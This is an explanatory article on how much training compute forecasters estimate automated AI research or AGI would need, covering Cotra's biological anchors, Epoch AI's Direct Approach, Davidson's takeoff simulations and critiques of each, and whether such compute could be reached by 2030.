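# How much training compute would automated AI research need, and could it be reached by 2030?

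## What is being estimated, and in what units

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work that engineers and scientists at AI companies do today: writing code, designing and running experiments, and deciding what to try next. Since 2020, several groups have estimated how much computation it would take to train a system that can do most or all of this work. Their estimates vary widely, partly because the evidence is thin and partly because the groups have different systems in mind and count computation in different ways.

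All the estimates start from the observation that training a modern AI model with more computation, and otherwise the same methods, usually makes it more capable. Better methods produce the same ability with less computation. Forecasters can therefore ask how much computation, with methods of a given quality, it would take to train a system that can do AI research. They like to put the question this way because money, chips and electricity are easier to project a few years ahead than scientific ideas.

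The question has an answer only if some amount of training compute would be enough, which would not be the case if AI lacks something that scaling cannot supply. In a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson explicitly assumed that a large enough training run would have produced human-level AI even with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, and that later improvements only reduce the compute needed. Davidson also left training data out of his model. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guesses that modelling data properly would push his own group's forecasts somewhat later, at least if AI-generated data turn out to be hard to rely on.

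### FLOP, software efficiency and effective compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The size of a training run is its training compute, the total number of FLOPs it uses, regardless of how fast the chips are. This includes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model then attempts tasks and developers adjust it according to whether it succeeded. It excludes researchers' earlier experiments and the computation used when people run the finished model.

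Forecasters write these totals in powers of ten, so 1e24 FLOP is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and they call a factor of ten an order of magnitude (OOM). Davidson took the largest training run when he wrote to be 3e24 FLOP. His median guess for training human-level AI with 2020 algorithms was 1e36 FLOP, about 11.5 OOMs more. He expected better algorithms to close part of that gap, so raw FLOP are not enough as a unit.

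Software efficiency is how many times less training compute a method needs than a reference year's method to reach the same ability. "Software" here includes better data as well as better algorithms. The research organisation Epoch AI explains efficiency gains with a graph of ability against training compute, where a better method moves the curve to the left and the size of the shift is the gain. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. A company that uses 10 times the FLOP with methods 3 times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute, an increase of about 1.5 OOMs.

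Davidson further splits FLOP into dollars spent and FLOP per dollar, so effective compute can grow through bigger budgets, better chips or better software. Software may be improving fastest. A contributor to Epoch AI's newsletter guesses that software efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. This is the contributor's own estimate, not Epoch AI's.

The words "the same ability" in this definition are a problem because, as the AI Futures Project points out, effective compute has no meaning until someone chooses a measure of ability. A new method could look ten times as efficient on one test and barely better on another. The project's forecasters call the idea that a single training-compute figure determines ability "increasingly fraught", and they now prefer to display the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI combines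 from many standard tests. In their 2026 model, each OOM of training compute adds a fixed number of ECI points, and better software adds more points each year. They set the current frontier at 161 points and its current growth at 15 points a year.

Some improvements help large runs more than small ones. They make the curve on Epoch AI's graph steeper as well as moving it left, so no single efficiency figure describes the gain. Distillation, or training a small model on the output of a larger one, also complicates the arithmetic. The small model looks extremely efficient, but only because the compute used to train the larger one isn't counted. It does not let a company whose largest run is 1e25 FLOP train a more capable model with another run of 1e25 FLOP.

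### Why every requirement needs a reference year

A compute requirement is the effective compute needed to train a system that reaches a stated milestone. Effective compute is measured relative to the algorithms of a reference year, so an estimate is only meaningful if it gives that year. Davidson's estimate, for example, is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If software in a later year is 1,000 times as efficient, training the same system takes 1e33 actual FLOP, but the requirement in 2020 terms is still 1e36.

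Davidson's report attaches 1e36 FLOP to 2020 algorithms, but elsewhere the same figure for the same model is labelled "2022 algorithms". How much this matters depends on the speed of software progress. Davidson conservatively assumed that efficiency doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, 1e36 FLOP in 2022 terms equals about 1.7e36 in 2020 terms, a trivial difference beside the other uncertainties. At tenfold a year, it would equal 1e38, a difference of two OOMs. The tenfold guess describes recent progress, so applying it to 2020–2022 only illustrates how large the error could be. Davidson's text defines the quantity in 2020 terms several times, so the 2020 label is more reliable.

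Davidson uses "2020 algorithms" to mean that experts in 2020 could have succeeded if given roughly two to five years to experiment with the new quantity of compute and design the run. His estimate therefore already assumes some tuning to the larger scale.

### The milestones, from weakest to strongest

Davidson's milestone, the weakest in common use, is AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their workflows, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could do remotely, so even a plumber's work includes some. Davidson estimates that such AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. He acknowledges that 20% is a fairly arbitrary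 starting point, since a one-off success such as automated driving might account for 5%, and at 50% the transformation would already be well under way. He also distinguishes being able to perform a task from automating it, which requires enough computing power to replace everyone who now does it.

The next milestone is the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's simulations use a more exact test, published with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). An AI system passes if a present-day AI project that replaced all its human coders with the system, and gave it 5% of the project's computing power, would move as fast as it would with only human coders and no AI. The test covers only coding, so people may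 still choose which experiments to run.

Thomas Kwa, of the evaluation organisation METR, uses a broader milestone. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development, without separating coding from research judgement. He assumes that the share never quite reaches 100%, which he considers conservative.

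An AI that replaces every human researcher must close that remaining gap. The AI Futures Project calls this a superhuman AI researcher. It has to pass the automated coder's test and match the best human researcher in "research taste" (skill at setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results) while using only 1% of the company's compute.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the strongest of the five milestones and has the least settled meaning. Davidson defines it as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The AI Futures Project uses the term only as a loose label for a group of milestones. For precise work, it refers instead to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The test is whether that AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology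 company's resources and three months to prepare.

The ordering is approximate, because Davidson's 20% is a share of the whole economy's cognitive work and the other early milestones concern AI companies alone. He expects AI research to be somewhat easier to automate than other work, and suggests that by the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already have automated 40% of tasks in research and development. An automated coder could therefore arrive before AI reaches Davidson's 20% milestone.

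The gaps between milestones are large enough to change the answer. Davidson's best guess is 1e32 FLOP for 20% of tasks and 1e36 FLOP for all of them, both in 2020 terms. The gap is four OOMs, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible. Kwa's formula gives a similar spread. He assumes that the automated share of AI research follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Across the range of steepness he allows, going from 50% to 99% takes between about three and eight OOMs. Someone who compares the AGI figure with the compute available in 2030 may therefore conclude that automated research is far out of reach when only full generality is. The opposite mistake is to take a figure for 20% of tasks, or for coding, as evidence that AI will soon run a laboratory without people.

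### Time horizon and coding uplift

No one milestone has been reached to everyone's satisfaction, so forecasters need a measure of progress towards them. The most widely used is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the horizon measures how long the task takes a human. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), METR's David Rein described a set of tasks that ran from a few seconds up to eight or ten hours of human work. METR timed people attempting many of the tasks and estimated the length of others.

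Human time puts very different tasks on one scale, but it does not capture everything that makes a task hard for a machine. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* points out that AI models fail simple spatial puzzles that people solve at a glance, but quickly finish rote mathematics that would take a person a very long time. A worse problem for forecasting is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite one does, because it expects AI eventually to beat humans at tasks of every length, at which point the time horizon would be infinite. Kwa, the first author of the paper that introduced the time horizon, left it out of his own forecasting model because he suspects the concept is too poorly defined to determine how fast the time horizon will grow.

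Coding uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up programmers' work, so 2x means twice as fast. Its advantage is that it can be calculated from the share of tasks AI automates. If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks so quickly that they take no human time, and programmers spread themselves over the remaining 1 − *f*, the work goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Kwa guesses that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, which gives an uplift between 1.33x and 2x. At 99%, the uplift would be 100x. The formula assumes that extra work on automated tasks cannot make up for missing work on human ones, and it covers only the speed of labour. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a company whose programmers work ten times as fast does not make discoveries ten times as fast.

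Uplift is still hard to measure. For 2026, the AI Futures Project weighs two estimates. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR believes is too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. An internal survey at the AI company Anthropic averaged 4x, but staff may well overrate the help they get. The project's Daniel Kokotajlo settles on 2x.

### Five kinds of evidence

Theoretical estimates try to determine how much compute a system would need before anyone has built it. They are based on the computation a human brain performs, the computation evolution needed to produce one, or scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to the size of its training run. Simulations such as Davidson's start with a requirement and calculate when it will be met, accounting for partly capable AI speeding up research along the way. They are informative about timing,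 but they do not independently confirm the requirement. Davidson used the same distribution of AGI requirements as the best-known brain-based forecast, so their agreement on the requirement is not additional evidence for it.

Experiments address a narrower part of the problem. Researchers train models of several sizes with old and new methods and directly measure how much compute each new method saves, but the models are very small. Epoch AI describes one such study that ran at no more than 1e18 FLOP and extrapolated its findings to 1e23.

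Other forecasters extrapolate trends in measured ability. They relate time horizon or another score to effective compute, extend the trend, and read off the compute at the score they think matches a milestone. The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that this method had become better evidence of how much compute AGI requires than comparison with the brain. Most of the uncertainty in this method comes from choosing the score that matches the milestone.

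The remaining evidence comes from observing current systems do AI research, including how much they help researchers. It needs the least extrapolation, because if a system already does part of the job, its training compute was enough for that part. Its weak point is the compute figure, which companies often do not disclose and outsiders then have to estimate.

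## Estimates from the human brain, evolution and scaling laws

Davidson took his figures for AGI from an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with 2020 algorithms. She started from the human brain, which proves that general intelligence is possible, but there is no obvious way to count the computation that produced it. One person's upbringing comes to about 1e24 FLOP, while the activity of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons comes to about 1e41. Cotra worked out six estimates, the biological anchors, adjusted them for the weaknesses she saw in 2020 methods, and gave each a probability.

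### What the model would have to do

Epoch AI's summary of the method describes a transformative model as one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, once many copies of it were running. For Cotra, this meant economic growth about ten times as fast as in 2020. She thought a model could cause that by taking over a large share of jobs, or by speeding up research on powerful technologies far more than tenfold. For the research case, she pictured an automated scientist and engineer that could do the hardest parts of the work and quickly absorb new ideas. Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, emphasizes research too. His lay summary of the report, Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, is about AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology.

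Automating AI research requires less than either description, and Cotra's anchors include no separate figure for coding or AI research. Her medians are therefore probably too high for an automated coder and may also be too high for 99% automation.

### The brain's speed and the compute of a childhood

Most of the anchors need an estimate of how fast the brain computes. Cotra drew on the work of Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought 1e15 FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. A crude estimate based on synapses, the connections between neurons, gives a similar figure. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each firing perhaps 0.1 to 2 times a second. Counting one operation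 per firing gives 1e13 to 2e15 FLOP per second. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, does about 4e17, so matching the brain's raw speed was already possible in 2020, and training was the expensive part.

The lifetime anchor estimates training compute from the computation a human brain does between birth and peak productivity, a period of about a billion seconds, or 32 years. At 1e15 FLOP per second, that is 1e15 × 1e9 = 1e24 FLOP. Cotra did not expect 2020 methods to learn as efficiently as a child, so she raised the median by about three orders of magnitude, to 1e27 FLOP.

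She calls the size of this shift somewhat arbitrary but gives reasons for making it large. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Neither came close to being transformative. Babies may also start with an evolved feel for faces, physics and language that a machine would have to acquire. When the researcher Paul Christiano briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts, he found that the human versions tend to cost three to five OOMs more to make.

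The last adjustment accounts for the fact that no company had trained a transformative model by 2020. AlphaStar used about 1e23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million, and if that much compute were enough, some company would presumably have trained such a model by then. Cotra therefore set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to zero and discounted values between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller discounts towards the top. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 1e28 FLOP. She gave the anchor a weight of 5%.

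In 2025 the research group Forethought made the same comparison, between an automated researcher trained with 1e28 FLOP and the compute of human learning. If a person uses 1e24 FLOP growing up, as Cotra estimates, the system would use 10,000 times as much. The comparison assumes the 1e28 figure, so it isn't evidence that 1e28 would be enough, but it does indicate how much training methods could still improve before they matched human learning. Cotra's own 1e28 figure assumes 2020 algorithms, so it agrees with Forethought's less closely than it appears to.

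### The neural-network anchors

Cotra put 65% of her probability on three anchors that borrow only the brain's speed and otherwise assume that the model learns the way 2020 networks did. She estimated the training compute as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set F at about 1e16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for less efficient designs. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, which she put at about 3e14 based on the typical ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs. With α around 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

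H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. This takes almost no time when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might take months when it is learning to choose research projects. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

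Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts with how slowly machines learned. GPT-3 had processed about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person for nearly any language-based job. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a human, and Cotra doubted that researchers could write a training procedure that learned so well. She thought they would more likely have to train a model to be a good learner. Evolution did this by selecting animals over generations lasting months or years, so training might need feedback on a similar timescale.

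She also saw several ways around this. People can reward behaviour now that will be useful later, as adults do with children's homework. Long chains of reasoning can be assembled from short steps, and skills learned on short problems sometimes carry over to long ones. In one of her toy calculations, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

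Cotra divided the range into short, medium and long horizons. The medium horizon runs from 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a midpoint of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. With K = 1,700, the value she uses elsewhere in the report, the formula gives 1e16 × 3.2e4 × 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8, or about 2e35 FLOP. Her published median for this horizon is 3e34. It need not equal the product of the central values because she combined full probability distributions, and a gap of less than one OOM matters little here. The medians for the short and long horizons are 1e31 and 1e38, so the choice of H alone changes the estimate by seven OOMs.

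The horizon for AI research could be fairly short. In 2020 Cotra already expected short-horizon training to improve models that write code, because running and testing code gives quick feedback. She also thought that some valuable work has a natural horizon of hours or days. But a bad choice of research direction may not show for weeks. Her framework therefore suggests that an automated coder would need training compute closer to the short-horizon estimate, and a complete AI researcher closer to the medium-horizon one, which is about 3.5 OOMs higher. Cotra did not draw this conclusion herself, and it assumes that a coder needs a model as large as the brain, which may be too pessimistic.

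### The genome and evolution anchors

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and a horizon of years, but sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5e8. Its rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes, which is much easier than searching among full-sized brains, and researchers might be able to do the same. The median estimate is 3e33 FLOP.

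Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly design such a network, because every parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. She also found some evidence against the anchor. If the genome set the number of examples, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does would cost only a few million dollars, and a laboratory would probably have tried and succeeded. Her formula instead gave about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million in 2020, which would explain why nobody had done it. She kept the anchor at 10% because the genome might still indicate how much of what a model learns needs long experience.

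For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation in all nervous systems at any moment. Animals with neurons have existed for about 1e16 seconds. Most of our ancestors were tiny, so she took the average one to be like a nematode worm, with a brain running at about 1e4 FLOP per second, and assumed a population of 1e21. This gives 1e25 FLOP per second and 1e41 FLOP in total. She thought researchers could be more efficient than natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness. She didn't adjust the figure for this, partly because it might be too low for other reasons, such as leaving out whatever came before true neurons.

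| Anchor | What it borrows from biology | Median FLOP (2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain speed; feedback within 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain speed; as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain speed; feedback within about 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
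| Long-horizon neural network | Brain speed; feedback after up to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra chose the weights by judgement and says other people could reasonably choose different ones. She was more confident about the upper end. By her estimate, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution, yet it was far more capable than the jellyfish-like animals at the start of that history. She gave about an 80% probability that the long-horizon amount of computation, or less, would be enough. Davidson's later median for AGI, 1e36, lies between her medium-horizon and long-horizon figures.

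### The Direct Approach: how long a model can pass for human

Epoch AI tried a method that doesn't rely on the brain. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) criticize Cotra's forecast for having many free variables, spanning more than 20 OOMs, and making no predictions that can be checked before human-level AI arrives. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, starts from how accurately a language model predicts text, which researchers can measure and forecast fairly well.

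A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Some of this loss is unavoidable because human writing is not fully predictable. The rest, called the excess loss, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of human writers.

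Excess loss also measures how easily a reader can tell the model's text from human text. Suppose an ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text of unknown origin. On average, each token of human text gives the judge an amount of evidence equal to the excess loss. A judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence needs about 1.8 units of evidence, which takes about ten tokens if the excess loss is 0.18 and about a hundred if it is 0.018. Barnett and Besiroglu call this number of tokens the model's k-performance. Liu explains in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving the excess loss roughly doubles the length of text a model can produce before it is detected.

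Human experts need more text than the ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu add a "slowdown", the factor by which they need more. They then assume that if experts cannot tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, however long they read, the model can do everything needed to write such papers.

The last step is to convert excess loss into compute, using a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022. In this law, excess loss falls steadily as model size and training data grow. With the best balance of the two, each tenfold increase in compute cuts excess loss by about 30%.

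Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* sets default values for the remaining inputs. The median slowdown is 53. For the length of text, the staff's answers to an internal poll gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000. A human judge who is 53 times slower than ideal needs about 93 units of evidence. Spread over 21,000 tokens, that allows the model an excess loss of about 0.0044 per token, and the scaling law reaches this level at about 5e34 FLOP. This is very close to Cotra's median for the medium horizon, but the agreement means little, because the result depends so heavily on the chosen length:

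| Length the model must sustain (tokens) | Compute needed, at the median slowdown and 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1e28 FLOP |
| 5,600 (Epoch AI's figure for an average scientific paper) | 1e31 FLOP |
| 21,000 | 5e34 FLOP |
| 222,000 | 2e41 FLOP |

Doubling the length takes about 90 times the compute, and making it ten times as long takes about 3 million times. Epoch AI's range for the length therefore spans 13 OOMs of compute. The slowdown has a similarly large effect, since a judge who needs ten times as much text tolerates ten times the excess loss. Epoch AI considers slowdowns from about 10 to 290 plausible, which adds about nine more OOMs of uncertainty. It acknowledges that nobody has reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot a machine, and Barnett and Besiroglu proposed experiments to measure this. The length that matters for AI research is harder to estimate, because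 research has no natural unit of text. A paper is short, but the code, logs and discussions behind it can run to far more than 222,000 tokens.

### Why the Direct Approach gives an upper bound

A model could do excellent research while writing in an obviously artificial way, just as a program can play Go better than any human in a style no expert would mistake for a person's. Training a model to pass as human would therefore be more than the job needs. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, which introduced the idea to forecasters, presents the result as an upper limit on how hard it is to train a model that reasons reliably at length. It does not claim that developers will train models to copy people exactly. It gives 1e40 FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound and a central estimate between 1e30 and 1e35 FLOP, with 2022 algorithms.

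Epoch AI then lowered its estimate to turn a bound into a best guess. It moved the whole distribution towards 1e25 FLOP, roughly the largest run at the time, leaving it five-sevenths as far away. If that distance is measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), 5e34 becomes about 1e32. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, a later forecast in the same tradition, is also centred on 1e32, assuming 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three OOMs. The two estimates are not independent, because the framework's figure rests partly on the Direct Approach and includes a similar downward adjustment. Once Epoch AI added projections for spending, chips and algorithms, its model gave a 57% chance that compute would reach the requirement for transformative AI by 2030. Epoch AI warned that this was an extrapolation and should not be read as its authors' overall view.

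The bound also depends on the scaling laws continuing to hold, so *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) calls it a conditional forecast of an upper bound. This is a strong condition, because the law gives an excess loss of about 0.2 at 1e24 FLOP and the calculation needs it to keep holding until the excess is about 45 times smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to models trained on internet text, and nobody knows whether it is that precise for scientific writing. If the loss levelled off early, no amount of compute would reach the target, and the calculation would give no upper bound.

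### Whether the brain tells us anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will be dangerous, rejects Cotra's method. He thinks the brain and a computer program use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. The first successful design might not have the quantities in Cotra's formula, for example if an important part of it were not a neural network. As evidence, he cites earlier forecasts. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power in the 1980s and forecast human-level machines for 2010 to 2020. People who later reasoned from evolution got absurdly large numbers because they did not foresee gradient descent, the method that trains today's networks. Yudkowsky expected Cotra's estimate to fail in the same way once researchers found something better. He also doubted that it was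 an upper bound, because he thought scaled-up versions of GPT-3 would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level.

Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues that the biological anchors report sets a soft upper bound on AI timelines. He accepts most of the specific criticisms of the report he has heard. But he reads it as estimating the cost of one brute-force route, training a very large network, and thinks that by the time that route is affordable, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. A new kind of AI would lower the compute requirement, which is compatible with that bound. He thought something close to the GPT design had a good chance of working at sufficient scale. He found Moravec's 1988 forecast impressive because most people then would have said that the machines it predicted were nowhere near. He also conceded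 that the anchors offer no reason to change their minds to people who expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to the brain.

This is a reasonable defence of the method, but Cotra did not use her numbers quite this way. She expected them to err on the high side for the reason Karnofsky gives, but decided that other considerations pushed in the opposite direction and treated them as a rough central estimate. Her median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI was 2050, which she moved to 2040 within two years. The bounding argument supports her compute figures much better than it supports the 2050 date.

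In 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander partly defended the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He agrees that its date now looks about twenty years too late, but attributes most of the error to Cotra's growth rates, particularly for algorithms, and little to the anchors. He also thinks her bet on smooth, measurable scaling has mostly proved right. The most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, is near the middle of the distribution, and he says that dropping all the others would barely change the forecast. He leaves open whether this was good method or good luck. Although no new paradigm had replaced deep learning, he gives Yudkowsky some credit for arguing that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought, with or without one.

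Alexander's argument against the short horizon is less convincing. He rules it out because METR's tests show that AI systems already handle tasks that take people seconds or minutes, without any sign of AGI. But METR's time horizon measures what a finished model can do, while Cotra's H is how long a model must wait for feedback during training. Under her short-horizon anchor, training on quick feedback would be enough for a model as large as the brain, trained with about 1e31 FLOP. A smaller model with a METR horizon of an hour does not contradict that. If anything, models that learned mainly from quick feedback and then succeeded at hour-long tasks would support the short-horizon anchor, since Cotra listed that kind of carry-over as one reason the horizon might be short.

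One critic replied that averaging the anchors hides their flaws. The critic argued that multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, and that using several anchors helps only if the methods behind them are grounded in reality. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, whose thinking has no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent. The critic saw the inclusion of such a number as a reason to distrust the rest of the report, even if an opposite error cancelled it out. The objection is strongest against the evolution anchor, which Cotra herself had thought about least, and weaker against the neural-network anchors, which use ordinary facts about how much data networks of a given size need.

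The same critic disputed that the paradigm had held. Since 2024, companies have gained a great deal by letting models reason for longer before answering, and this changed how ability grows with training compute, which Cotra had relied on. Another participant answered that such reasoning soon costs more than hiring people to do the work, so it was worth perhaps two years of progress and left the long-run dynamics mostly unchanged. How much this change undermines Cotra's framework depends on whether newer training methods still produce predictable gains in ability as compute grows. Researchers can settle that by measuring current models, but not by making comparisons with the brain.

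## Simulations that automate the economy task by task

In Cotra's forecast, transformative AI arrives when someone can afford a large enough training run, and weaker systems do nothing to bring that date forward. In the Full Takeoff Model, the simulation in Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, AI instead takes over work gradually, including work on better chips and algorithms, and this speeds up the growth of later training runs. Davidson defines "takeoff" as the period between AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can readily automate all of them.

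### From one requirement to a curve

Davidson built the curve from two numbers. The first is the AGI requirement of 1e36 FLOP. He derived it from Cotra's distribution by assuming that AGI needs ten times as much compute as transformative AI, and by giving a 4% probability, rather than 10%, that it needs more compute than evolution used. The second is what he calls the effective FLOP gap, the factor of 10,000 between that requirement and the 1e32 FLOP needed to automate 20% of tasks.

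Davidson had only indirect evidence for the size of the gap between the training compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and that needed to automate all of them. GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller estimate. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large might add about 120, which seemed to him enough to close the gap. If a model ten times as large needs 100 times the training compute, the gap is two orders of magnitude. But this treats intelligence as a single scale. Davidson points out that AI may be far better at some tasks than others, so quite limited systems could automate many tasks early.

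Training methods could also widen the gap. If feedback within seconds is enough to train AI for 20% of tasks but the rest need feedback over months, the gap exceeds five OOMs. However, companies often have to redesign a job before they can automate part of it. This narrows the gap, because an AI good enough to make the redesign worthwhile may be nearly good enough to do the whole job. On balance, Davidson judges the gap to be four OOMs.

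The model's code uses the gap to space out the entire curve. It takes the seventh root of the gap as a unit, which is about 3.7 for a gap of 10,000. To get the compute for 50% of tasks, it divides the AGI requirement by this unit four times:

1e36 ÷ (10,000^(1/7))^4 = 1e36 ÷ 10^(16/7) ≈ 5e33 FLOP

Dividing seven times gives 1e32, the level at which AI automates 20% of tasks. Dividing 10.5 times gives 1e30, where AI automates its first tasks. The code fills in the rest by drawing straight lines between these points on a logarithmic scale of compute. A single straight line from 20% to 100% would move the halfway mark only slightly, to about 3e33. With either method, automating half of all tasks takes a few hundred times less compute than automating all of them.

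### Thresholds for AI research

Davidson set separate, slightly lower thresholds for software and hardware research because developers have plenty of code to train on, the work rarely involves handling physical objects, and researchers know their own tasks well.

In his example, AI can do 40% of these research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy. On the economy's curve, 40% of tasks takes about 1.4e33 FLOP, 14 times as much as 20%. If every research threshold is lower by that factor, half of the research tasks would take about 4e32 FLOP and all of them about 7e34, roughly one OOM less than AGI. This is probably the most generous reading, because the factor of 14 rests on one illustrative figure and Davidson calls the difference in thresholds slight. His research tasks also include chip design, which an AI company could leave to others while it automated its own work.

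### How automation speeds up the next training run

At each time step, the simulation uses the curve to convert the effective compute of the largest training run into the share of tasks that AI can do. It then calculates how much software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending grow.

Some of the growth comes from higher investment. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate 6% of the economy's cognitive tasks, which takes about 5e30 FLOP on his curve. After that, the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips triples every year until it reaches a cap, while total spending on those chips doubles about every three years. Research spending also rises. He estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar but only 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

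As in the formula for coding uplift, when AI automates a fraction *f* of research tasks, it multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − *f*). Davidson also allows a large surplus of AI work on the automated tasks to make up for some of the shortage elsewhere. Under his best guess for how well it does so, output could be multiplied by up to 1/(1 − *f*)^3. Automating half of the tasks therefore speeds up research two to eight times, and automating three quarters speeds it up four to 64 times. However much AI labour is available, a lack of computing power for experiments can still limit software progress.

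Davidson did the calculation in stages, which isolates the effect of automation. Simply adding growth rates, with no AI doing research, gives about half an OOM a year, so crossing a gap of four OOMs takes about eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully, including additional bottlenecks, raised the estimate to about 12 years. Letting AI do part of the work then cut it to about five.

One reader objected that a company which trains an AGI has only one copy of it, and that the chips to run enough copies would be too expensive to change much at first. The model does account for the compute needed to run copies, but with Davidson's settings, training takes about 13 OOMs more compute than running one AGI for a working year. He calculated that by the time anyone could train an AGI, there would be enough computing power to run about ten trillion of them. This surplus depends on the high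 training requirement. He notes that if AGI took less than 1e28 FLOP to train, there might not be enough chips to run the copies needed to speed up research significantly.

Spare computing power could also reduce the training requirement, because a model can partly make up for a smaller training run by using more computing power on each problem. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times as large. Davidson thought this kind of substitution might cut the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs. Including this effect brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

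### What a lower requirement changes

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn settings. The median year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, and one simulation in ten got there before 2030. When he repeated this with a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP, the median year moved to 2033, and one simulation in five got there by mid-2028. The median takeoff also shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. A low requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. It also means that the largest training run still uses only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so companies can cross much of the gap by using more of them.

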